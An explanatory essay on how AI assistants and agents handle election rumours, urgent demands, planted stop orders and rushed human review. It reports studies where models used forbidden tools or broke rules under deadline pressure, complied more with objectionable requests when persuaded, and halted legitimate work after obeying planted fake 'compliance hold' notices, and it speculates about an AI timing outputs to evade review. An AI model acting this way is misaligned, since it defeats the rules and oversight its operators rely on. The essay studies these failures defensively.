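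Finding a label is strong evidence that AI made a picture, but finding none is only weak evidence that the picture is real. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of being AI-made, and a check finds labels in 30% of AI-made pictures and never in real ones. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls only to 41% (0.35 / 0.85). A forger who removes the label, or uses a tool that never adds one, makes the check weaker still. Even a correct result may not answer the user's question. Several of the errors Full Fact recorded involved real videos with false captions, and a campaign could illustrate a true announcement with an AI-made picture.

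### Four ways to answer

An assistant that declines to answer can't spread the rumour, and the company that makes it can't be accused of taking sides. But the user still wants to know, and will probably go back to where the rumour is spreading. NPR found that chatbots challenged false stories more often than ordinary search results did, so many users would be worse off without an answer.

Sending the user to an official source works well when an official body decides the matter, as it does with polling hours or who is on the ballot. In 2024 Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. State election officials asked X to fix it, noting that other companies already directed users with such questions to a reliable voting site. States United Democracy Center (2026) found that fewer than half of nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026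 directed voters to their state's election website. For an accusation against a candidate, there is usually no official page to send users to. Norden also raised the problem of a government agency that publishes false claims itself.

In the most useful answer, the assistant says who has confirmed the claim, who has denied it and what evidence is missing. This kind of answer also depends most on the quality of the search. If the assistant finds no confirmation, there may be none or it may have searched badly, and failed searches were the most common error in the BBC test. The assistant should therefore say when and where it searched.

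The assistant can also warn that the timing is itself a reason for care, even if its search finds nothing. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes crude AI-made images that spread after two deaths in the news, and argues that they worked because they came out before any official details. But the same warning would cast doubt on a true story that breaks late, so the assistant should present the timing as a reason to check the claim, not as proof that it is false.

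Declining to answer makes sense only for the part of a question that the assistant can't judge, such as whether a voice on a recording is genuine. For the rest, the assistant should describe the evidence, link to an official body if one can settle the matter, and mention the claim's timing if a decision is coming soon.

### What the companies do

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use official sources and web search. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has shown American users information on voter registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that compiles it with election officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes links to official sources, web search for breaking news, and live vote counts from the Associated Press once polls close. The company has previewed a tool that checks whether an image came from OpenAI's products,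 but says such tools aren't a complete solution.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends questions about voting in the US midterms to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. Anthropic also used more than 600 prompts to test whether Claude would search the web when asked about the midterms. Two models searched 92% and 95% of the time. Searching helps prevent outdated answers, but these rates don't measure whether the searches found anything reliable.

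These measures suit questions about how to vote and who won. Neither announcement sets a rule for a claim about a candidate that no reliable source has confirmed or denied.

### A candidate who may have withdrawn

Suppose a video in the style of a television bulletin appears at 9:05 p.m. on the eve of an election and reports that a candidate, Maria Lund, has withdrawn. A fake video made the same claim about Catherine Connolly in Ireland. At 9:40 a supporter asks an assistant whether the report is true. The assistant's search returns a dozen copies of the video and nothing else about a withdrawal. The broadcaster's website has no such story. The election authority's list of candidates, last updated at 6 p.m., still includes Lund.

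A good answer would be:

> I can't confirm that Maria Lund has withdrawn. I searched at 9:41 p.m. and found the claim only in copies of one video, which first appeared at about 9:05. The broadcaster whose logo it uses has no such story on its website. The election authority still lists her as a candidate, but it last updated that page at 6 p.m., so she could have withdrawn since then. A statement from the authority or on Lund's own website would settle it. Fake withdrawal videos have appeared just before other elections, so I'd be careful with this one until you see a statement. You don't need to decide anything tonight. Polls are open 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. tomorrow, so you can check the authority's website or ring its helpline before you vote. If it still lists her and has announced no change, you can treat her as a candidate. I'd hold off sharing the video until you've checked.

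The sample answer states the uncertainty first because users may not read to the end. NPR describes an answer in which Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The sample answer ends by giving the voter a default in case nobody settles the question in time. This default relies on the official list, which a forger can't change by posting a video.

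The time of the search matters too. Lund might publish a denial at 9:50, and the user won't see it unless they ask again. The user might also send a screenshot of the answer to friends who read it at midnight.

A credulous assistant might answer like this:

> Yes, Maria Lund withdrew from the race this evening. Several sources are sharing a news bulletin that announces her decision. You may want to look at the remaining candidates before you vote tomorrow.

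The "multiple sources" are copies of one video, and the advice could lose Lund a vote. Models have even invented support for a rumour. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on Chinese news and rumours. One model confirmed a made-up story about a butcher who killed 12 people, citing a police report that didn't exist. Invented facts were the most common flaw in the explanations the researchers examined.

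An assistant can also be too dismissive:

> No, that video is a deepfake. Maria Lund is still running, and you should ignore claims like this so close to an election.

If the video is fake, this answer is right by luck, since nothing in the search showed how the video was made. The answer also gives the user no way to check it. Candidates do sometimes withdraw suddenly. When Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, he announced it in a letter on X, and for the first few minutes there was little other evidence. An assistant that treated every surprising withdrawal as fake would have misled people about one of the biggest stories of that year.

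The assistant would have to answer differently if the video instead accused Lund of a crime. Her denial wouldn't settle the matter, the list of candidates would be irrelevant, and a proper check might take weeks. The assistant could still report who had made the accusation, whether any reporter had spoken to that person, and how Lund had replied. It should also tell the user that there may be no answer before the polls close. It couldn't offer a safe default, because a voter can go wrong either by believing a false accusation or by ignoring a true one. The voter would then decide how much weight to give an unproven accusation.

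## How an AI agent should handle demands to act at once

An AI agent can send a payment or delete a file itself, seconds after reading a message that demands it, whereas a voter who asks an assistant about a rumour still decides what to do. Checking the demand against a contract or an approval record may take the agent only a few seconds more. But urgent demands lead some agents to break rules they would otherwise follow, and false warnings lead some to stop work that should go ahead.

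### What urgency does to a model

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on models. In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated substances. Half of the requests used one of seven persuasion techniques, and the other half were similar but used none. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

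When the request suggested that time was running out, compliance rose from 54% to 63%. This 9-point gain was below the average of 16 points, and far below the 36 points gained by first getting the model to agree to a related, easier request. The ranking of the techniques might change with different prompts, because each technique's effect depended heavily on its wording. The researchers also picked substances that the models refused to discuss only some of the time, so the rates don't describe how often these models help with dangerous requests in general.

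All three models date from the second half of 2025 and reason before they answer. The team's earlier study, on the older GPT-4o mini, found an increase from 33.4% to 72.1%. Reasoning may have made models more resistant, but the earlier study also made a milder request, so the two increases aren't directly comparable.

An urgent tone can change a model's behavior even without any information about time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents with no clock negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When agents running the chat version of GPT-5.1 learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. With a countdown at every turn, they reached one in 32%. A brief reminder at every turn to act with urgency, without saying how much time was left, worked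 better than the countdown.

In this experiment, the deadline was real, and the countdown raised the number of deals without making the offers noticeably worse. But a deceiver can easily add a similar countdown to a message.

The effect also varied between models. A countdown raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72% but made almost no difference to a small Qwen model. Telling GPT-5.1 to keep track of the time itself helped a lot, but the same instruction slightly hurt GPT-5 mini. A developer who wants an agent to meet real deadlines should therefore give it a clock and test how the agent uses it.

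### Deadlines and broken rules

Agreeing to a request in a chat is different from taking a forbidden action. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models tasks with two tools for completing them. One tool was permitted but always returned an error. The other worked, but the instructions forbade it and described the harm it would do. The models then received up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people pressing them to finish. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour.

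Under time pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 46.4% of scenarios on average, compared with 18.6% before any pressure. OpenAI's o3 used it in 12.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81.8%. The models almost always answered correctly when asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, so they weren't confused about the rule.

In this test, five other kinds of pressure, such as the threat of financial loss, had effects comparable to those of deadlines, with averages between 43% and 49%. Runs with pressure could also last 13 rounds instead of one, with the permitted tool failing every time, so repeated failure may explain some of the increase. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would do the same.

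*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes how an agent can persuade itself to break a rule. The agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without a plane. After several searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and it decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request was not worded urgently, the agent reported that no permitted route existed.

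Across Jiang and Tang's tests, GPT-4o followed 71% of the rules under low pressure but 55% under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69% to 47%. Neither stating the rules more prominently nor asking GPT-4o to review its plan first prevented its drop. With the review, it followed 53% of the rules under high pressure, and its reasoning contained slightly more elaborate excuses.

Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the system that makes the plan. This reduced Gemini's drop from 22.4 percentage points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. Many of the urgent tasks also had a goal that no permitted action could achieve, so the agent still had a strong reason to break the rule when the urgency was hidden.

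The best evidence on newer models comes from *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a simulated second-hand market. Each model controlled 20 of the 100 traders for seven simulated days. In one version, the 20 traders also had to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. Nobody told them to cheat, and the usual instructions to trade honestly still applied.

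With the targets and deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. Most of the increase came from doing more business, because the traders also agreed 32% more deals. The attempts rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 per hundred deals. The users benefited modestly, with 12% of the traders meeting both targets, compared with 7% of those without deadlines.

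The simulated market didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. If it had, the seller couldn't have promised the same item twice, however rushed the seller was. Blocking a forbidden action in software is more dependable than asking an agent under pressure to remember the rule.

### False orders to stop

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit agents that stop at any sign of trouble, which a developer might tell them to do in response to these results. Xiao planted a false "urgent compliance hold", a notice not to publish, send or submit anything, in material that agents read during legitimate work. The notice was labelled as coming from an unverified outside source, and the official records contained no such hold.

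The table gives the share of 51 tasks that each agent completed without the notice but failed with it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini was the hardest model to fool under ordinary instructions but the easiest under cautious ones. Under cautious instructions, it still completed 96% of the tasks that had no false notice, so a developer who tested those instructions only on normal work would have seen nothing wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 71% of those normal tasks under cautious instructions, compared with 88% under ordinary ones, so the false notice may not explain all of its failures.

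The agents were largely following the instruction to stop if they found any warning. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw that the file's record marked the file as approved with no restrictions, but it still obeyed the notice.

Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records, or against the content itself, before stopping. This version also labelled sources by how much the agent could trust them. The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed despite the false notice, out of 15 on analysing documents and 16 on writing and publishing them.

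| Tasks | Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Check the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Analysis | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Checking worked very well in the analysis tasks. In the publishing tasks, it always beat the cautious instruction, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly better with ordinary instructions than with checking. Agents may be more hesitant when the next step makes something public. There were only 16 tasks, so a difference of six points is one task.

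A real company would also have to produce the trust labels, and an attacker might forge them. When Xiao put a false label on the notice in the analysis tasks, the agents still rarely stopped, and in the runs Xiao inspected, they had looked at the official records. When Xiao changed the records themselves, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the tasks. Stopping was the correct response to those records, so an attacker who can edit them can still halt the work.

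An agent may also react more to a warning's tone than to its content, in which case it would obey a false warning that was worded forcefully and overlook a true one that was stated plainly. In seven of Xiao's analysis tasks, the agent was supposed to obey a legal hold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped every time when the hold used capital letters and words like "forbidden", but never when the document gave the same hold as plain facts, such as a case number and the date of a subpoena. The difference disappeared in the publishing tasks. But Sehwag and colleagues found something similar when they gave a forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings about it unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini then used the tool in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%.

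Ignoring urgent orders to stop isn't safe either. Bangladesh Bank's 2016 stop requests were genuine, and most of the money left the accounts in Manila after they arrived. A genuine warning can also arrive before anyone has updated the official record. If the action is hard to undo and the record doesn't settle the question, the agent should ask whoever is responsible for the hold before going ahead.

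### Who can give an agent orders

An agent needs a way to tell an order from text that merely contains one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. The Spec's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user. Web pages, documents and search results have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking gives it to them.

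Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's invoices, and one invoice demands payment within the hour. Under these rules, the agent should mention the demand in its summary but not pay the invoice. If the user had told the agent to pay all invoices from known suppliers, that instruction, not the invoice, would give it some authority to pay.

Urgency doesn't raise a message's rank. The Spec tells models not to let a lower-ranked message change how they interpret a higher-ranked rule, whether the message contains an order or a moral argument. A claim that people will die unless the agent breaks a rule is a moral argument. If that claim were enough to justify breaking the rule, anyone could get the agent to break it by typing the claim.

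Under the Spec, the model should also take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If two of the Spec's fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing. These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking. They do mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which matters when the reason for a demand is invented.

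A ranking by source fails if a thief takes over the user's account, because the thief's messages then carry the user's authority. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec. GPT-5.4 came out after the Spec's October version and still complied with some of Xiao's notices, which had no authority.

Users can protect themselves further by setting narrow limits in advance. A firm might let its agent pay invoices of up to $2,000 to accounts already on file, until 6 p.m. on Friday. A demand for $50,000 to a new account is then outside the agent's permission, however urgent it sounds. At 6 p.m. on Friday the agent stops and needs fresh permission, so a fraudster can't exploit an instruction that somebody gave weeks ago and forgot. Ideally the payment system enforces these limits, so that they don't depend on the agent's judgement.

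### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

An agent that is permitted to carry out a demand still has to decide whether to act at once or check first. As with holds, it should choose the option with the lower expected loss. If p is the chance that the demand is false, waiting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × K, where K is the loss from delaying a genuine demand. Acting at once has an expected loss of p × L, where L is the loss from acting on a false one.

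Suppose an agent receives a request to transfer $50,000 that is 90% likely to be genuine. A delay would cost $500 if the request is genuine, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × $500 = $450. Acting at once would lose the $50,000 if the request is not genuine, so it has an expected cost of 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000. The agent should therefore wait, even though the request is probably genuine. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

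| Chance that the request is genuine | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 | $25,000 |
| 90% | $450 | $5,000 |
| 99% | $495 | $500 |
| 99.9% | $499.50 | $50 |

The two costs are equal when p = K / (K + L), which is about 1% in this example. The agent should pay without checking only if it is more than 99% sure the request is genuine, and a convincing email can't justify that much confidence.

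Real checks miss some frauds. If the check catches 80% of false requests, waiting costs the same $450 plus 0.1 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $1,000 for the frauds it misses. The total of $1,450 is still far below $5,000.

The weak point in the calculation is K, the cost of delay, because the person making the demand often supplies it. With a 10% chance of fraud, acting at once becomes the better choice if a delay would cost more than about $5,600. A fraudster can exceed that figure by writing that the firm will lose a $200,000 contract unless the money arrives by five o'clock. Honest suppliers exaggerate too. The agent should therefore look for the cost of delay in a source the sender doesn't control, such as the late-payment clause in the signed contract. If it finds no support for a large penalty, it should be more suspicious of the demand.

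It's also better to think of the choice as a policy than as a single decision. Many firms may run the same model, so a story that gets money out of one agent will probably work on others, and fraudsters will reuse it. An agent that pays whenever the stated penalty is high enough would soon receive many more false demands with high penalties, and the 10% figure would no longer be right.

The same comparison applies to orders to stop. Suppose an agent receives a notice not to publish a report that is due at 5 p.m., and there is a 5% chance that the notice is genuine. Publishing despite a genuine hold would cost $20,000, and missing the deadline would cost $3,000. Publishing therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.95 × $3,000 = $2,850. But if the agent can check the approval record in ten seconds, checking first is better than either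 because its expected cost is close to zero.

### When waiting is more dangerous

Suppose a user tells an agent that a friend has taken a lot of pills and won't wake up. The agent can't confirm this, and some people invent emergencies. But if the story is true, a delay could be fatal, and if it is false, calling for help wastes an ambulance trip.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the overdose is real, that an unnecessary ambulance costs $2,000, and that waiting for confirmation would raise the risk of death from a real overdose by five percentage points. Calling at once has an expected cost of 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000. Waiting adds 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% to the chance that the friend dies. Waiting would be better only if a life were worth less than $40,000. These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would change the conclusion.

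The agent should tell the user to call the emergency number immediately, or make the call itself if it is able and permitted to. It can ask what the friend took, and when, once help is on the way. An agent with a general rule to do nothing when in doubt would handle this case badly.

The emergency justifies calling for help, but not every request that cites it. If a second message asked for $5,000 so that a clinic would admit the friend, calling an ambulance would still be right, but the transfer should wait until the claim has been checked. Emergency calls can also do harm. If a stranger emails an agent asking it to send armed police to an address, L is no longer small, because a false report could get somebody killed. The agent should tell the sender to contact the police directly.

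### A procedure for urgent demands

Suppose a firm's agent receives an email at 4:20 p.m. on a Friday, sent in the name of a supplier, Harwell Supplies. The sender says Harwell will cancel a shipment unless the firm pays $50,000 into a new bank account by 5 p.m.

1. **Find the source of the deadline.** The agent should look for the deadline in the contract, the firm's calendar or an official website. If it appears only in the email, the sender may have invented it. Here the contract makes the invoice due on Tuesday, so the firm has four days instead of 40 minutes. The agent should read the current time from a clock.

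2. **Check out of band.** Somebody should ring Harwell on the number in the firm's own records, just as a relative should after an emergency call. If the call takes ten minutes, even the false deadline leaves a margin of 30. For an order to stop work, the equivalent check is to look at the approval record or ask the department that issues such orders.

3. **Do the reversible part now.** The agent can confirm that the firm has enough money and prepare the payment without releasing it. If Harwell confirms the request, the payment can then leave within seconds. An action counts as reversible only if the firm can undo it without anyone else's consent. A scheduled payment that the firm can cancel until Tuesday qualifies until then. A small "test" payment doesn't, because only the recipient can return it.

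4. **Report what is waiting.** The agent should tell the person responsible what it has and hasn't done, what would settle the question, and what will happen if nobody replies.

A good report would be:

> I've prepared but not released the $50,000 payment that an email from Harwell Supplies asked for by 5 p.m. today. The email gives a new bank account, and our contract says the invoice isn't due until Tuesday. Could you ring Harwell on the number in our supplier records and ask whether they sent the email and changed their account? If I don't hear from you, I'll keep the payment on hold and remind you at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the request is genuine, we need to release the money by Tuesday.

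The report matters because Harwell will go unpaid on Tuesday if the request is genuine and nobody knows that the agent has stopped. If the agent reported only "payment pending", the reader would not know that a phone call was needed.

Silence must not count as approval for a payment like this one, because a fraudster who writes late on a Friday expects nobody to answer. The firm can choose a different default for routine payments where delay does more harm. For example, wages in the usual amounts to accounts the firm has paid for years could go out on time even if nobody replies. A request to change one employee's account details just before payday should delay only that employee's payment.

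## Reviewing AI outputs when time is short

Reviewers have to work in a hurry when an agent asks for approval on a Friday evening, or when an AI system delivers a report, code or a recommendation just before a decision that depends on it. An honest mistake does as much damage as a lie if it arrives too late for a reviewer to find it.

### Why outputs arrive late

Outputs can reach reviewers late because of a heavy workload, because somebody gains from the delay, or because the AI system times its delivery to avoid scrutiny. Only the first explanation has much evidence.

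*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The analysis includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often unreviewed actions do harm.

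Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough capacity on average. Suppose they can handle 10 outputs an hour and 8 arrive. If arrivals and review times vary randomly, as the simplest queueing model assumes, an output takes an average of 1 / (10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, from arrival to finished review. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it takes two hours. A team that adopts a faster AI system can therefore start missing deadlines after a small rise in output.

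Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely they examine an agent's work depends partly on time pressure. If hurried reviewers approve more, a team with weak work has a reason to submit it late, but nobody seems to have shown that teams do this with AI outputs. The closest evidence is about companies selling shares. Those whose shares later did badly tended to give investors less time to read the prospectus, though even that may have an innocent explanation.

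There seems to be no documented case of an AI system delaying its work to escape review. A system whose training rewards approval could learn to do so if late work were approved more often. A single late output doesn't prove deliberate delay, because an overloaded system also delivers late. To test for it, a developer could vary the reviewers' hours at random and record when sound and flawed outputs arrive. If flawed outputs kept arriving near the end of the shift as the hours changed, and sound ones didn't, workload would be a poor explanation.

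### Using AI advice in a hurry

Hurry makes people worse at judging headlines, but a reviewer of AI work also sees the AI's answer, which can help or mislead. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to imaginary aliens. Some people saw timers that pressed them to answer quickly. One group got no AI advice, one saw it before answering, one saw it only after giving a first answer, and one got a mixture. In the table, over-reliance means following the AI when it was wrong.

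| AI advice | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before answering | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before answering | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The AI's advice helped people most when they were in a hurry. With a timer, those who saw the advice first were 23 percentage points more accurate than those who got no advice, compared with 11 points when there was no timer. But they also accepted far more of the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a review works, because the reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes.

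Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance but took time. In 20 minutes, a hurried person could do about 29 puzzles when the advice came first and 22 when it came afterwards. The extra speed may matter more than the reduced over-reliance for routine work, but it probably doesn't for hard puzzles, at least among people who tend to over-rely on AI. In an exploratory analysis of the group that got mixed help, these people were right 55% of the time when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first.

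In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared. So giving a rushed reviewer an extra half-hour may not make the review careful.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied more on the AI when their time was limited.

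The sample was small and did only one task, and other results conflict. According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that people rely more on tools under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. An organisation that depends on hurried reviewers should measure how many errors those reviewers catch in its own work.

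### Approval as a habit

Reviewers can also stop looking because they have approved so many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

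An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for this check as the new default. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so people may do better in real work. The testers would have added little to the check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and they see it before anyone has spent hours on the task.

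Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How people gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
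|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model decided which actions needed approval | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules the person set beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, so the comparison is not perfectly random. Still, the result suggests a rule protects people mainly when it leaves no decision for later.

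Asking the user fewer questions may be more effective. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running its agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes can do little damage, cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. A user with ten minutes to review 100 prompts has six seconds for each, while 16 prompts would leave about 37 seconds for each. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, or the agent could do unreviewed damage outside it.

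### The deadline and the submission cut-off

A team that submits work for review shouldn't also control the deadline, because it could then shorten the review whenever the work was weak. Whoever is responsible for the decision should set the deadline and check whether anything really depends on meeting it.

That person can then work backwards to a submission cut-off, the latest time at which reviewers will accept work for this decision:

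hours needed = number of outputs / outputs reviewed per hour

Suppose a company releases a software update at 6 p.m. and its AI system has written 60 changes for it. If the reviewers can check 10 changes an hour, they need six hours, so the cut-off is noon. Each change takes only six minutes to review, but the last one waits behind 59 others, so its V in the formula for the time margin is six hours.

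If all 60 changes arrive at 4 p.m. instead, the reviewers can check 20 properly or give each of the 60 a third of the usual time. If three of the changes contain serious errors and the reviewers pick 20 at random, they have a 71% chance of checking at least one bad change but only a 3% chance of checking all three. They would do better to check the riskiest 20 and leave the other 40 out of the release.

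The noon cut-off leaves no spare time. If ten changes fail and need a second review, the total of 70 reviews takes seven hours. Allowing another half-hour to repair the last failure moves the cut-off to 10:30 a.m. If half of the reviewers are away, even the original 60 reviews take 12 hours, so the changes have to arrive the day before.

A late change should wait for the next release. If managers regularly make exceptions, teams will learn that they can ignore the cut-off. A change edited after noon should count as new, or a team could submit a rough draft at 11:59 and replace it at five.

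### A minimum review time

Some reviewers will approve an output in seconds, however much time they have. A company can stop this by keeping the approval button inactive for a few minutes, but the reviewer can still wait without reading. Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest it would be better to have the reviewer spend that time writing down what the answer should be before seeing the AI's version. For a code change, the reviewer might first list what the change should affect.

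The minimum review time also reduces how many outputs each person can review. If someone reviews 10 outputs an hour, a minimum of ten minutes each reduces that to six, and 60 outputs then take ten hours. If the company doesn't move the cut-off to match, reviewers will have to break either the minimum or the cut-off.

Managers can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the work. Airport X-ray machines do this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. If reviewers catch only 3 of 20 planted errors in a month, their approvals are weak evidence that the work is sound, however long they spent on it. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and software must remove them before release even if the reviewer approves the work.

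### When the review runs out of time

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines the programs that connect AI models to their tools and ask people for approval. Four of the five programs tested wait indefinitely for an answer. The paper recommends that requests never be answered automatically while the program is running. If the user stops the agent, the program should withdraw every open request, so that a tap on the phone an hour later can't approve an abandoned action.

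An agent may write a calm explanation for a dangerous command, so the program should show its own warning before the agent's explanation. One safer design lets people refuse a request from a locked phone but not approve it. When a program restarts, it may cancel an open request and record it as refused, even though nobody refused it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the opposite default. An AI checker reviewed each action that an agent proposed in simulated airline and shop tasks. If the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one so that the task could continue. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and only one of the 28 ended in success, so overriding the checker gained almost nothing.

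Anthropic's automatic check returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That is a safer default if the user then looks carefully, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been a weak safeguard.

Most work that meets the cut-off should stay on hold by default until it is reviewed, even if the reviewers are slow. Work that misses the cut-off should be refused for that decision. If late work could be approved automatically when the review time ran out, the easiest way to avoid review would be to submit late, at 5:50 p.m. for example. A manager who wants to override the default should have to sign for the override by name.

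### Releasing in stages

A company that has to release something before the review is complete can limit the damage by releasing it to a few customers first. If a faulty update would cost $100,000 an hour with every customer using it, it would cost about $1,000 an hour with 1% of them. The company can extend the release if nothing goes wrong and withdraw it if something does.

A staged release only works for faults that show up quickly and that the company can reverse. Suppose the first 1% is 500 customers and a fault affects one customer in 10,000. The chance that any of the 500 runs into it is about 5%, so a first hour without problems is weak evidence that the update is safe. If the fault leaks private data, withdrawing the update won't undo the leak. A staged release can shorten the review of reversible changes, but changes that delete or publish something need a full review first.

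### Nights, weekends and emergencies

An output that arrives at 7 p.m. on Friday waits 62 hours if the next reviewer starts at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company can pay somebody to be on call, or it can reduce what the system may do while nobody is there. A sensible compromise is to let the on-call reviewer stop or reverse an action but not approve a new one with serious consequences. A tired reviewer woken at 3 a.m. can then do less harm by mistake.

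Some emergencies can't wait even for the on-call reviewer, so people have to approve a fallback plan in advance. When an electricity grid's frequency drops too far, for example, relays disconnect some customers within seconds. Engineers chose the relay settings long before, so nobody has to judge at that moment whether cutting off a district is justified.

An AI system could have similar permission to restore the last approved version of a website if the current one fails. Reviewers can spend days checking the plan for this in advance, and during the emergency the system only has to check whether the agreed condition holds. The condition should rest on evidence that a single error or forged message can't produce, such as readings from two independent monitors. The plan should also list what the system may not do, and it should expire, because a plan that was safe last year may now delete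 something important.

### What automatic checks can do

Software can check some things far faster than a person can. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks an agent's typed commands before they run. It checks that each command is well formed, calls a program that exists, and uses options that program accepts. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The false alarm rate fell to 7.0% when it could abstain on ambiguous options. A check typically took 2.55 milliseconds, so it uses almost none of the time available for review.

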